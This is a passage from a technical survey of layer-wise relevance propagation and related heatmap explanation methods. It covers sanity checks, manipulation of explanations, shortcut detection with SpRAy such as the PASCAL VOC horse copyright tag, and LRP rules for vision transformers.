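| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

On AlexNet, contrastive LRP did best. On VGG-16, it barely improved on ordinary LRP and did clearly worse than guided backpropagation, even though guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test. The measurement is poorly suited to the question, though, because in a photograph with one main object, a method can do well by finding the most conspicuous thing, whatever class it is meant to explain.

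Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, therefore repeated the masking for the class that VGG-16 ranked second. Masking the highest point of an ordinary LRP heatmap raised the probability of that class. They infer that this happened because the point lay on the object of the top-ranked class. This is direct evidence that the z+ rule can mark the wrong object.

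They also changed the subtraction. With 1,000 classes, spreading the penalty evenly gives "elephant" only 1/999 of it, even if an elephant is standing next to the zebra. Their version starts from the gradient of the softmax probability $P_t$ of the explained class $t$:

$$R_t = P_t(1 - P_t), \qquad R_n = -P_t P_n \quad \text{for every other class } n.$$

If the network gives zebra a probability of 0.6, elephant 0.3 and all other classes together 0.1, zebra starts with a relevance of 0.24, elephant with −0.18 and the other classes together with −0.06. Most of the penalty now goes to elephant, the most likely competitor.

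For the second-ranked class, this version lowered the probability more than any other method at every patch width from 1 to 9 pixels. For the correct class, it beat the other LRP methods, but Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, did slightly better at widths of 5 pixels or more. Iwana and colleagues also report that the heatmaps were poor when the object filled the image or was a minor part of it, as with some chocolate sauce. In the second case, the penalties for other classes overwhelmed the object.

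In both methods, the starting values add up to zero, so the heatmap no longer divides the class score among the pixels. Instead, it shows why the network scores one class higher than others, a narrower question than the one LRP was designed to answer.

### Objections to the randomisation test

The randomisation test has critics too. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that its results conflict with those of tests that damage the image. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants do badly when the network's weights are randomised. But when they replaced the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies, the same methods clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Most of these researchers had co-written the paper that introduced LRP, so they had a stake in the answer,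 but readers can check their arguments.

One concerns noise. If two patches have the same average brightness, and one ignores a small constant, their SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within the patches and $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance. With variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, the SSIM is 0.5. Adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to both patches raises the variances to 2 and leaves the covariance at 0.5, so the SSIM falls to 0.25. The heatmaps have become worse, but the test result has improved. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage.

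Randomising from the top leaves the trained lower layers in place for most of the test. If these layers don't respond to a stretch of grass, the layers above can't either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, lake water and grass stayed irrelevant, while a golf ball, the hole and the flagstick kept their relevance.

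Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose a neuron receives ten strong activations and ten weak ones, and every strong one is at least ten times as large as every weak one. If the strong group's random contribution is positive, their theorem implies that the weak group's contribution has at most about a 3% chance of matching or exceeding it.

Skip connections preserve even more of a network's output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the new logits still correlated strongly with the old ones. The LRP heatmap hardly changed, which was correct because the output had hardly changed either.

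They conclude that the test can show whether a heatmap responds to the weights at all, but that it shouldn't be used to rank methods that do respond. This is a good reason to distrust small differences in SSIM. It doesn't answer the criticism of the z+ rule, because the random-class test doesn't change any weights. Noise may make the gradient look better in that test, but it can't explain why the z+ heatmaps of two classes are nearly identical.

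The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determines the label. On these images, the gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that mattered and gave visibly different maps for a random network. Guided backpropagation therefore passed, although it was the best-known failure of 2018.

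Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) revised the test in two ways in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their smooth version averages each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing heatmaps, and randomises the network from the bottom up. The averaging hurt gradient methods and hardly affected the z+ rule or guided backpropagation. But the largest difference between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise that this averaging can remove therefore accounts for only a small part of the difference.

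The other version randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the heatmap becomes. If $\xi$ is the entropy of the heatmap's values, $e$ the original heatmap and $\hat{e}$ the one from the random network, the score is

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on four combinations of network and data set. No method was consistently the best, and none of the heatmaps became as disordered as random noise. The score they used doesn't compare heatmaps for different classes, so a method could do well on it and still draw the same heatmap for "cat" and "dog".

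### Choosing the heatmap by altering the image

A heatmap can also change when neither the class nor its score does. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered photographs so slightly that the change was hardly visible, and gave them almost any heatmap they wanted. To do this, they searched for an image $x'$ near the original $x$ that minimises

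$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2.$$

Here $h$ is the heatmap, $h^t$ is the target heatmap and $g$ is the network's output. The first term pulls the heatmap towards the target, and the second keeps the output where it was. The constant γ sets the balance between them and is unrelated to LRP-γ.

"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" reports attacks on six explanation methods for VGG-16, using 100 randomly selected ImageNet images for each method. The attacks altered each image so that its heatmap would resemble that of another photograph. LRP, with the z+ rule and the bounded-input rule at the pixels, was as open to manipulation as the other methods. A photograph of a dog received the heatmap of a cat, and in another example the heatmap spelled out a sentence saying it had been manipulated. Every image kept its original classification, and the network's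 output typically changed by about 0.001.

LRP heatmaps were much steadier than gradient maps under slight random noise. Evidently, that doesn't protect them against changes designed to mislead. Upper layers have little influence on a z+ heatmap, but lower-layer activations still shape it, and an attacker can alter those activations by changing the pixels.

Someone who controls the training can manipulate the network instead. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) starts from the fact that real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. A network can have almost any slopes in directions that lead out of this part without affecting its scores on real images. For example, if two inputs are always equal in the data, the functions $x_1$ and $5x_1 - 4x_2$ always agree on that data. Both give 1 at the point (1, 1), but LRP-0 assigns the inputs relevances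 of (1, 0) for the first function and (5, −4) for the second.

Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the manipulation of images to the curvature of the surface formed by all images with the same score. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, so a tiny step across an edge can greatly change the gradient's direction while the score stays the same.

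Their remedy rounds off the edges. To compute the heatmap, but not the prediction, they replace each ReLU with the softplus function,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right),$$

which is close to a ReLU for large β and smoother for small β. (This β is unrelated to the one in LRP-αβ.) In the small network from the worked example, the input sum of $h_2$ went from 0.02 to −0.02 when $x_1$ fell from 0.51 to 0.49. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 1 to 0 there, while the slope of a softplus with β = 1 goes from 0.505 to 0.495.

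For the gradient, they proved that the change in direction is at most β times the distance along the surface, multiplied by a constant that depends on the weights. They have no such proof for LRP, but smoothing worked for all six methods in practice. With β around 1, the heatmaps of the manipulated photographs were again close to the originals. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed heatmaps were also much less successful. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network, while the softplus method needed one.

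The smoothed heatmap explains a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction. Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested whether such a change makes explanations less accurate, and they also replaced max-pooling with a smoother function. They used infidelity, a measure of how well a heatmap predicts the effect of changes to the input, and found that smoothing could make explanations more reliable by that measure.

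## Horse photographs with a copyright tag

About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007 have a small copyright tag at the bottom, often in the left corner. These photographs come from a single online collection of horse pictures. Researchers used the dataset's 9,963 images as a benchmark for years without noticing that the tag distinguished horses from the other classes. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues discovered this in 2016 from the LRP heatmaps of a classifier that had learned to use the tag, as they report in *Analyzing Classifiers*.

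This was a Fisher vector classifier, a refinement of the bag-of-words design. It describes small patches of a greyscale image by their edges and records how they deviate from 256 typical patterns. It does this for the whole image, for three strips and for four quarters. A linear classifier for each class scores the combined record, so a pattern can count as evidence in one part of the image and not in another.

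Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the Fisher vector classifier with CaffeNet, which they had trained further on PASCAL VOC. They measured average precision, which is high if the images that contain an object rank above those that don't. CaffeNet scored clearly higher over all 20 classes (72.1% against 60.0%), but only slightly higher for horses (81.6% against 80.5%). The test photographs had the same tags as the training photographs, so these results did not reveal a problem.

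### Removing the tag from a horse and adding it to a car

For one horse photograph, CaffeNet's heatmap marked the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector heatmap had almost all its relevance in the bottom left corner, on the tag. The same group's *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* describes what happened when they edited the images:

| Photograph | Tag | Does the Fisher vector classifier detect a horse? |
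|---|---|---|
| Horse | Original tag | Yes |
| Horse | Removed | No |
| Sports car on a meadow | None | No |
| Sports car on a meadow | Added | Yes |

Removing the tag also removed the relevance from the corner and left the rest of the heatmap unchanged. CaffeNet's prediction and heatmap stayed practically the same. The paper calls this kind of shortcut a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer.

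The edits cover only a few images, but the tag's effect also appears across the whole test set. The Fisher vector classifier detected a much larger share of the horse photographs with a tag than of those without one, while the tag made little difference to CaffeNet.

Such comparisons can mislead without heatmaps. Both classifiers also found more of the horses in photographs with show-jumping hurdles, but only the Fisher vector classifier seems to use the hurdles. Its heatmaps mark them, while CaffeNet's mark the horse and the rider's knees. CaffeNet probably does better on these photographs because they often show a horse head-on in mid-jump, a view it seems to recognise well. Editing out the hurdles would test more directly whether each classifier uses them.

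The group attributes the shortcut partly to dividing images into strips and quarters, which lets the classifier focus on one corner, and partly to the small, uniform training set. CaffeNet was pretrained on ImageNet, which has classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel", so it had good features for horses before it was trained on any tagged images.

### Relevance outside the bounding box

To measure how much a classifier relies on an object's surroundings, Lapuschkin and colleagues compare the average positive relevance of a pixel outside the bounding box with that of a pixel inside it:

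$$\mu = \frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\mathrm{out}}|}\sum_{q \in P_{\mathrm{out}}} R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{\mathrm{in}}|}\sum_{p \in P_{\mathrm{in}}} R_p}.$$

If pixels average 0.5 inside the box and 0.1 outside, the ratio is 0.2. The formula resembles the inside-box score that Kohlbrenner and colleagues later used to rank LRP rules, but here the aim is to learn about the classifier. The averages for six of the classes were:

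| Class | Fisher vectors | CaffeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Sheep | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Chair | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Sofa | 0.58 | 0.61 |

The Fisher vector classifier recognised aeroplanes largely by the sky and boats by the water. Boats below the horizon received negative relevance because they covered some of the water. When the group tested a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the image counted as strong evidence against "boat", and the classifier predicted "aeroplane". For CaffeNet, the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for "boat".

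A low ratio doesn't mean a classifier has learned the object's shape. For sheep, the Fisher vector classifier relied on the texture of the wool, which lies inside the box, and reached an average precision of 50%. CaffeNet used the animal's outline and reached 74%.

Chairs and sofas are the exception to CaffeNet's focus on the object. They often appear together in pictures of living rooms, along with tables and potted plants, so the network can learn to treat one as evidence for another. The propagation rule may also explain some of the high ratio, since the group used α = 2 and β = 1 in every layer of CaffeNet instead of a composite.

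The ratio for horses is unremarkable, even though this is the class with the tag. Most horse photographs have no tag, and in the rest the tag covers few pixels, so its effect does not show in the averages.

### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which takes too long for a large data set. Their 2019 paper therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can look at a few examples from each group:

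1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 × 20, by adding up the relevance in each cell of a grid.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.
4. Work out from the network of links how many separate groups there are, and assign each heatmap to a group.

The fourth step uses a matrix $W$, whose entry $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between heatmaps $i$ and $j$, and a diagonal matrix $D$ with the total strength of each heatmap's links. The eigenvalues of

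$$L = D - W$$

reveal the groups, because the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. Suppose there are four heatmaps, with a link of strength 1 between A and B and another between C and D. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If B and C also have a weak link of 0.1, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. Only one is now exactly zero, but the large gap after the second still indicates two groups. (The 2019 paper uses a normalised version of $L$, so that it can compare classes with different numbers of images.)

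SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps into four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted the copyright tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The same analysis gave only one clear group for the photographs themselves and for CaffeNet's heatmaps, so the separation came from how the Fisher vector classifier used the images.

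SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in CaffeNet that the researchers had missed when inspecting heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand. CaffeNet needs square images, so they had extended each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edges. For aeroplanes in flight, this often produced plain blue bands at the top and bottom, and one cluster of heatmaps showed relevance on these bands. Filling the bands with random noise lowered the aeroplane score more than any other filling they tried, while sky blue lowered it much less. In photographs without aeroplanes, bands of a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score.

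CaffeNet doesn't depend mainly on the bands, but they lie outside the object, and "aeroplane" had the lowest context ratio of all CaffeNet's classes. An average over a class can therefore miss the kind of shortcut that clustering is good at finding, one that affects a small group of images.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy to larger collections. Besides reading the number of groups from the eigenvalues, it uses the eigenvectors to place every heatmap on a two-dimensional map, where a person can look for clusters. ImageNet contains shortcuts like the horse tag. VGG-16 uses watermarks in Chinese characters as evidence for "carton", according to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022). *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to classifiers of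 brain scans and clusters the scans as well as the heatmaps.

### A test with known shortcuts

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, checked how well SpRAy finds shortcuts when the right answer is known. They used five data sets, each with two classes and one shortcut:

| Data set | Task | Shortcut | Usable SpRAy labels |
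|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | Both versions |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | One of two versions |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender | Neither version |
| Camelyon17 | Cancerous or healthy tissue | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | One of two versions |
| Follicles | Early or growing ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | Yes (one version) |

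Each data set had 1,000 images for training and validation, except Follicles, which they used unchanged. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in each class followed the shortcut. In the asymmetric version, 98% of the images in one class followed it, and the other class was evenly split. The rare combinations, such as a smiling face with a faint watermark, had eight training and two validation images each.

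Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 on each version. The network trained on the symmetric watermark data classified 94% of the validation images correctly, because these contained the same shortcut. On test images with all four combinations in equal numbers, its accuracy was 51%, barely better than guessing.

SpRAy had to label each image by its shortcut, such as a bold or faint watermark. Its labels were almost perfect on Squares. On the symmetric watermark data, it put 30 non-smiling faces in the group with bold watermarks, but only six belonged there. This is disappointing for a method that became known for finding a copyright tag in horse photographs, but that tag was either present or absent, while these watermarks appear in every image and vary continuously in opacity. The horse data also had far more than eight examples.

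Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional maps. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't know could repeat their results. Sometimes the clusters followed a different feature, such as a black bar across some tissue images or the background colour of the portraits. These clusters may not be errors, since the network could also have used those features.

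They then tried to correct the networks with five methods, four of which need the shortcut labels. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each combination. Group DRO retrains the whole network with more weight on the combinations it classifies least accurately. P-ClArC finds the direction in a hidden layer that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it from the activations. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction.

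The fifth method, CFKD, needs no such labels. It alters images until the network changes its answer, asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed too, and adds the images for which it hasn't to the training data. The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations in percent, first with the true labels and then with SpRAy's:

| Data set | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
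|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
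| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

This comparison uses LRP only to produce SpRAy's labels. With these labels, P-ClArC still improved the network on all five data sets, but RR-ClArC made it worse on Follicles. Several results were better with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones, which can't be because SpRAy's labels were more accurate. Delzer and Bender chose among the corrected networks using validation sets with as few as two images per rare combination, so chance had a large effect.

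CFKD had the highest average accuracy on six of the nine data set versions, even when the other methods had the true labels. However, Bender had helped develop CFKD, and its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on data without the shortcut. This teacher gave CFKD information that the other methods didn't have.

### From the location to the feature

A heatmap shows where the evidence is, but the viewer has to guess which feature the network used there. For the horse tag, the guess was easy and the edits confirmed it. In the smiling data, every photograph has a watermark in the same corner, and the useful clue is its opacity. Relevance in that corner doesn't show whether the network used the watermark's opacity, its shape or just its presence. A colour cast is even harder to identify because it covers the whole image and overlaps with everything else the network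 might use.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) introduced concept relevance propagation (CRP), which splits the heatmap by feature. It does this using the channels of a hidden layer. Each channel holds the output of one filter at every position, and channels in the higher layers often respond to things a person can name. CRP runs LRP from the class score down to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of all channels but one to zero, and continues to the pixels. The resulting heatmap shows which parts of the image contributed to the class score through that channel.

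The small network from the worked example shows the effect if its two hidden neurons are treated as channels. Under LRP-0, the inputs had relevances of −1 and 3. Keeping only $h_1$ gives (1, 2), and keeping only $h_2$ gives (−2, 1). These add up to the original relevances, but they also show that $x_1$ supports the score through $h_1$ and opposes it more strongly through $h_2$.

Delzer and Bender describe how this applies to a portrait of an unsmiling face from the smiling data. The ordinary heatmap for "not smiling" had positive relevance on the mouth and negative relevance on a bold watermark. CRP can restrict the explanation to channels that respond to mouths, or to those that respond to watermarks, and produce a separate heatmap for each. The CRP paper also adds relevance maximisation, which shows what a channel responds to by finding the inputs that make it most relevant.

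A person still has to name the feature, and a channel may respond to several things or to nothing recognisable. With the z+ propagation rule, heatmaps barely depend on how relevance is distributed in the upper layers, so two channels that are active in the same place could get almost identical heatmaps even if they respond to different features.

SpRAy can also cluster the relevances of hidden channels instead of pixels, which can separate features that overlap in the image. When Delzer and Bender tried this, a layer in the middle of the network worked better than one near the output for detecting the brightness of the background in Squares, while more complex shortcuts usually needed a layer near the output. They needed a lot of trial and error to find the right layer.

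A feature can also correspond to a combination of channels. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* looks for such combinations. In VGG-16, one of them captured the relevance of the watermarks on the cartons. Subtracting its excess relevance from the "carton" score reduced the network's reliance on the watermark.

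## Vision transformers and the rules for layers that multiply signals

The rules so far divide relevance in proportion to the terms of a weighted sum. They work because the weights are the same for every image, so each input contributes its own term. A layer that multiplies two signals has no such terms if both signals depend on the image. For example, if a neuron multiplies activations of 2 and 3 to get 6, and its relevance is also 6, there is no separate term for each input by which to divide that relevance.

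| Treatment | To the 2 | To the 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| The 2 counts as a fixed weight | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Gradient × input counts the product twice, because the derivative with respect to each factor is the other factor. LRP-0 does the same when applied to each factor in turn. The other two treatments both conserve relevance, so conservation alone is no reason to prefer one of them. The equal split matches the Shapley value, because the product stays at zero until both factors are present. Whichever factor comes second therefore adds the whole 6, and averaging over the two orders gives each factor 3.

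### Renormalisation in early ImageNet networks

LRP first met this problem in networks like AlexNet. Their local renormalisation layers divide each activation $x_k$ by a term that grows with the activations around it:

$$y_k = \frac{x_k}{\left(1 + b\sum_i x_i^2\right)^c}.$$

*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compares two ways to propagate relevance through these layers. The simpler one treats the denominator as a constant and passes all relevance to $x_k$. The other uses a Taylor expansion, which also assigns some relevance to the neighbours. With $b = c = 1$, $x_k = 2$ and a single neighbour at 1, the terms are 0.40 for $x_k$ and −0.11 for the neighbour. The neighbour's term has the opposite sign because the neighbour reduced the output.

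Both treatments were tested by replacing the highest-ranked pixels with random colours in 5,000 images each from ImageNet and MIT Places. The Taylor expansion clearly improved LRP-ε with ε = 0.01 and ε = 1, made it somewhat worse with ε = 100, and hardly affected LRP-αβ. LRP-ε also did better with ε = 1 than with ε = 0.01 under both treatments, which agrees with the later search for ε on VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

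### Attention, softmax and layer normalisation

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, called a token. ViT-B/16, a widely used model, cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches and uses 768 numbers for each. It also adds a class token, which belongs to no patch. The tokens pass through 12 blocks, where they exchange information through attention, and the model then computes the logits from the class token.

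An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a match score. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. In matrix form,

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. Take a head that attends to two tokens with match scores of 1.1 and 0. The weights are then 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are 5 and 1, the output is 4, and we can let its relevance be 4 too.

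Applying LRP-0 to each factor doubles the relevance in both matrix products. In the example, the values would get 4 and the attention weights another 4. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) prove in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that the usual propagation conserves relevance when a layer adds two signals, but not always when it multiplies them.

The softmax has a different problem, which is that part of its output cannot be attributed to any of its input scores. When all $N$ scores are zero, it still outputs $1/N$ for each, much as a neuron with a bias produces an output when its inputs are zero.

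Each block also contains layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the activations leaves the result unchanged, so the gradient in that direction is almost zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that gradient × input passes down only the fraction

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

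of the relevance, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant inside the layer that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and the common choice of $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, about a millionth remains.

For the attention head, the total relevance from gradient × input exceeds the output by twice the covariance between match scores and values. In the example this covariance is about 0.82, so an output of 4 yields a total relevance of 5.65, whereas the other component nearly erases the relevance.

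### Rescaling both shares

Chefer and colleagues propagate relevance to both factors, then rescale the two totals so that they sum to the relevance of the product. Each factor's share depends on the absolute value of its total, so in the 2 × 3 example both factors get 3.

They use the same rescaling at skip connections, where large values can cancel. If the skip connection contributes 1,001 and the block contributes −1,000, the sum is 1, and the unscaled rule multiplies the relevance by 1,001 and −1,000. After rescaling, each gets about half the relevance. This prevents extreme values but gives the block positive relevance even though it lowered the sum, as does the split by absolute size that Otsuki and colleagues used for ResNet-50.

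To make their heatmap, they multiply the relevance of each attention weight by its gradient in every block, average over the heads and keep only positive values. They then combine the blocks by matrix multiplication, read off one value per patch and enlarge the result to the size of the image. The resulting values no longer divide the logit among the pixels and can't show evidence against a class.

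Chefer and colleagues tested this on ViT-B with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve, in percent. If the relevance ranking is good, the area is small when the most relevant pixels are masked first and large when the least relevant are masked first.

| Method | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
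|---|---|---|
| LRP following positive contributions | 41.94 | 43.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| Attention weights of the last block | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| LRP, stopped at the last block | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.03 | 54.16 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of all blocks and ignores the class. It still did far better than LRP propagated down to the pixels. With that version of LRP, the order in which pixels were removed made almost no difference. LRP therefore can't simply use the same rules for a transformer as for VGG-16.

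The new method did only slightly better than simpler variants. Using only the last block raised the first number from 17.03 to 18.01, so combining all the blocks improved the result by about one point. Grad-CAM was the only gradient method in the comparison.

### Attention weights as constants

Ali and colleagues return to a real decomposition by treating the attention weights as fixed, so that the head computes a weighted sum of the values and LRP-0 applies. In the example, the two values get 3.75 and 0.25, which add up to 4. The queries and keys get no relevance, so the heatmap can't show why the head attended to one patch more than another.

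They also treat the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant, which leaves only the subtraction of the mean. For activations of 3 and 1, the first output before division is 3 − 2 = 1, to which the 3 contributes 1.5 and the 1 contributes −0.5. If this output has a relevance of 2, the inputs get relevances of 3 and −1.

In code, one marks the attention weights and the divisors as constants and then computes gradient × input. This usually takes less time than computing the ordinary gradient, and never more.

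Ali and colleagues developed the rules mostly on text. Their only image test used handwritten digits, which they converted into graphs of small regions. They added regions to an empty graph, most relevant first, and measured the area under the curve of the correct digit's probability. Gradient × input scored 0.942 and the new rules 0.948. On the same data, the sums of the gradient × input values were almost anticorrelated with the network's outputs, while the sums from the new rules followed the outputs closely. Correcting the sums hardly changed the ranking here, so a method can rank regions well without conserving relevance.

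### AttnLRP and the contribution of LRP-γ

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, let relevance reach the queries and keys as well. They use the equal split for products, so in the example the values get 1.875 and 0.125 and the attention weights get the same amounts. For the softmax, a Taylor expansion at the actual scores gives

$$R_i = x_i\Big(R_i^{\mathrm{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\mathrm{out}}\Big),$$

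where $x_i$ is a match score, $s_i$ is the attention weight it produces and $R_i^{\mathrm{out}}$ is the relevance of that weight. The score of 1.1 gets 1.1 × (1.875 − 0.75 × 2) = 0.41, and the score of 0 gets nothing. An equal split then divides the 0.41 between query and key. The other 1.59 units stay with the softmax, as relevance stays with a bias.

Earlier proposals required the softmax to pass on all the relevance it received. Achtibat and colleagues show that this can make the calculation unstable, because a score of zero may receive relevance, and the layer below then divides by zero or by a tiny constant. When they tried such rules on the language model Llama 2-7b, relevances reached about $10^{15}$. They keep Ali and colleagues' treatment of layer normalisation and derive it from deep Taylor decomposition.

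They tested the method on ViT-B/16 with 3,200 ImageNet images. They set pixels to zero, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two logit curves. A larger area indicates a better explanation.

| Method | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 |
| Random order | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 |
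| Attention rollout | 1.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
| Fixed attention weights, LRP-ε | 2.53 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 |
| Fixed attention weights, LRP-γ | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP, LRP-γ | 6.19 |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for about 100 regions of the image, using 2,000 altered copies. AttnLRP beat it with a single backward pass.

The last rows also show that most of the improvement on images came from LRP-γ, a rule that people already used for convolutional networks. With fixed attention weights, replacing LRP-ε by LRP-γ outside the attention heads raised the score by 3.53. AttnLRP's additional rules for products and the softmax raised it by only 0.13. Because this difference is small, Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax for standard vision transformers if speed matters. They also warn that γ must suit the model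 and the data.

### The relevance of a patch's position

Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens. Many vision transformers therefore add a learned list of numbers to each patch token to encode its position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier methods drop the relevance of these numbers, which breaks conservation at the input. If $E$ is one number from the patch's content and $P$ is the number added for its position, they assign

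$$R_P = \frac{P}{P + E + \varepsilon}\, R.$$

With $E = 1$, $P = 3$ and a relevance of 8, the content gets 2 and the position gets 6. Previous heatmaps would show only the content's 2. Some transformers instead encode position by rotating the queries and keys in every block. For these, the correction starts from AttnLRP and collects half the relevance of both the rotated queries and the rotated keys.

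Bakish and colleagues draw the heatmap by adding up the positive relevance of content and position for each patch. They drop the negative values, so the heatmap doesn't add up to the logit even though the propagation conserves it. They report significantly better results than AttnLRP on DeiT in perturbation and segmentation tests, and their maps cover more of the object with fewer gaps.

It is debatable whether a heatmap of the pixels should include the position's share of the relevance. The learned position numbers are the same for every image, so they act like a bias that differs from patch to patch. Assigning their relevance to the patch corrects the total, but it also credits the patch for numbers that don't depend on its pixels. The segmentation test has the same weakness as the bounding-box scores.

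### Rules for single operations

A new network often contains a new kind of layer, which needs its own rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead introduces DynamicLRP, which has rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. It follows the computation graph, the record of operations that software like PyTorch keeps for computing gradients. In 15 networks, these rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 operations.

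The graph lacks some of the numbers LRP needs. The derivative of $a + b$ is 1 for both inputs, so PyTorch doesn't store $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP handles this with what Lee and Millan Arias call a promise:

1. Postpone the division and continue down the graph.
2. Find the nearest operation that has stored a usable activation.
3. Recompute the missing values from there.
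4. Divide the relevance and pass it through the operations skipped in the meantime.

ViT-B/16 has 779 operations in its graph and needs 224 promises. For additions, DynamicLRP also divides relevance by absolute size.

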